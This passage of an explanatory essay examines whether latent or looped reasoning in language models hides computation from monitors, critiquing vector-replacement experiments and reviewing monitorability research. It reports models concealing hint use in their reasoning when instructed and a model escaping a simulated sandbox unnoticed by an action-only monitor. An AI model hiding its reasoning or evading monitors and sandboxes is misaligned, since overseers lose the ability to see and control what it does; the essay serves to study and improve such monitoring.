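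To address the second question, Yang and colleagues replaced the injected vector at every latent position and checked the final answer. On problems that the model had solved with latent reasoning, replacing the vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by 66.7 percentage points. Using random vectors of the same length (norm) reduced it by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps reduced it by 19.0.

### Why the replacement matters

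Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps perform computation specific to each problem, and that the answer depends on the particular vector. The result with zeros seems to support this, but the result with random vectors is evidence against it, since the model still solved 90.5% of the problems. A random vector would destroy any intermediate result the model needed as thoroughly as zeros would, because Qwen3-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016.

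Replacing the injected vector with zeros can do damage even if the vector contained nothing about the problem. Suppose later layers work out the answer from the question and then multiply it by the vector's length. Zeros would wipe out the answer, but a random vector of the same length would leave it intact. Such random vectors preserve only the original's length, although Yang and colleagues suggest that they do little harm because they preserve "local geometry". The simplest reading of the results is that Switch needs an input of roughly normal size at these positions and makes little use of its content.

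The 9.5-point drop could still reflect lost information on a few problems. It could also come from the choice of problems, since the model had already solved all of them, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Across the whole test, accuracy was 72% with random vectors, 70% with the latent steps skipped and 42% with zeros, while the same training run normally scored 72.6%. Yang and colleagues don't state how many problems the smaller set contained. Their percentages match a set of 21, with 14 failures for zeros, two for random vectors and four for skipping. If the set did contain 21 problems, the finding that skipping lowers the score twice as much as random vectors depends on a difference of two problems.

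A better replacement is a vector from a different problem, which is typical for the model but has the wrong content. *CALR* (2026) tried this on two other latent-reasoning models: Render-of-Thought, which uses continuous vectors, and DLR-SFT, which uses a fixed set of codes.

| Replacement | Switch, problems it had solved | Render-of-Thought | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43% | 53% |
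| Zeros | 33.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Random | 90.5% | 1% | 52% |
| Removed | 81.0% | 1% | 51% |
| The same constant every time | not tested | 43% | about 53% |
| Taken from another problem | not tested | 42% | about 53% |

Render-of-Thought fails without its latent vectors but still works with vectors from a different problem, so the vectors can't encode the reasoning for a particular problem. An experimenter who had only removed the vectors or replaced them with random ones would have concluded that they do. DLR-SFT barely depends on its codes.

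A swap is most convincing when it changes the answer as the experimenter predicted. Say a problem asks for 3 × 4 + 5, and a latent vector supposedly holds the product, 12. The experimenter replaces it with the vector from a run on 3 × 6 + 5. If the answer changes from 17 to 23, the vector carries the product. If it stays at 17, the model either doesn't use the vector or has worked out the product again from the question. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) sets a similar standard. It first compares latent vectors with the model's representations of written reasoning, then tests whether changing the latent vectors changes the output predictably.

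Yang and colleagues also conclude that the useful computation happens in a single step, as the model enters the latent block, because the model is ready to write the closing marker immediately. But training always put that marker at a fixed distance from the start of the block, and the interventions replaced all the latent vectors together, so neither result shows at which step the computation happens. Replacing only the first vector, and then only the later ones, would test the claim.

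### Extra loops and written reasoning

There is also little evidence that looped models replace written steps with hidden ones. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which loops some of its layers, on arithmetic problems with written reasoning suppressed. The decoded vectors showed little sign of a step-by-step calculation, and their apparent meaning changed sharply from one layer to the next. A decoder can miss a calculation in an unfamiliar format, but a hidden calculation that replaced written reasoning should have produced more correct answers whether or not the decoder could read it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, extra loops improved accuracy only marginally, leaving it far below that of models that write out their reasoning.

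Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops change what a model writes, without examining its hidden vectors. They gave two versions of Ouro, a looped model, questions with a hint. In most tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. Another language model read the reasoning and judged whether it attributed the answer to the hint. The score adjusts for questions that Ouro could answer without the hint. For example, if accuracy is 40% without the hint and 80% with it, at least half of the correct answers are due to the hint. If the judging model finds that the reasoning attributes 30% of the correct answers to the hint, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

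When the instructions told the smaller Ouro model to hide its use of the hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered the score on three of the eight tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy don't explain the drops. Hidden reasoning might, but there are other possible explanations. In some examples, the model worked out an answer and then used the hint to check it. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor, although the two kinds of model also differed in their training.

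### Why monitoring is getting harder

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

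凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives AISI's main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor saw only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

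These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a model uses recurrence. GPT-6 Astra does use it, in the form of loops. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* recounts that OpenAI denies that recurrent depth caused Astra's lower monitorability.

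In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does better text prediction after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their written reasoning, so an ordinary transformer can also become harder to monitor.

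### Translating activity into text

If written reasoning reveals less, a monitor can also use the model's internal activity. The logit lens turns a vector into a list of single words. More ambitious tools use a second language model trained to describe a vector in sentences or answer questions about it. These tools don't require a recurrent model. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this kind of translation is proving workable at Anthropic, which already bases some production monitors on it. Lindsey also writes that the tools are too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

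Like any powerful probe, a translator can do its own reasoning. In the problem 3 × 4 + 5, a translator can report "12" from a vector that contains only the 3 and the 4, even if the model never multiplied them. The translator may also guess based on what usually appears in such problems, and a wrong guess can be as fluent as a correct description.

One check is to compare the translation with a raw-input baseline, a language model that sees only the question. If the baseline predicts the first model's later answers just as well without the translation, the translation has added nothing. Another check is to give the translator a vector from a different problem without indicating the swap. Its description should change to fit the new vector. Experimenters can also give the first model a secret that doesn't appear in its output and test whether the translator finds it.

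To test whether the model uses what the translation describes, an experimenter can train another network to turn descriptions back into vectors. The experimenter changes "12" to "18" in the description and replaces the original vector with one made from the edited description. If the translation is right and the model uses the product, the answer should change from 17 to 23. It would be much weaker evidence if the model still answered 17 with a vector made from the unedited description, because Switch usually kept its answer even with a random vector.
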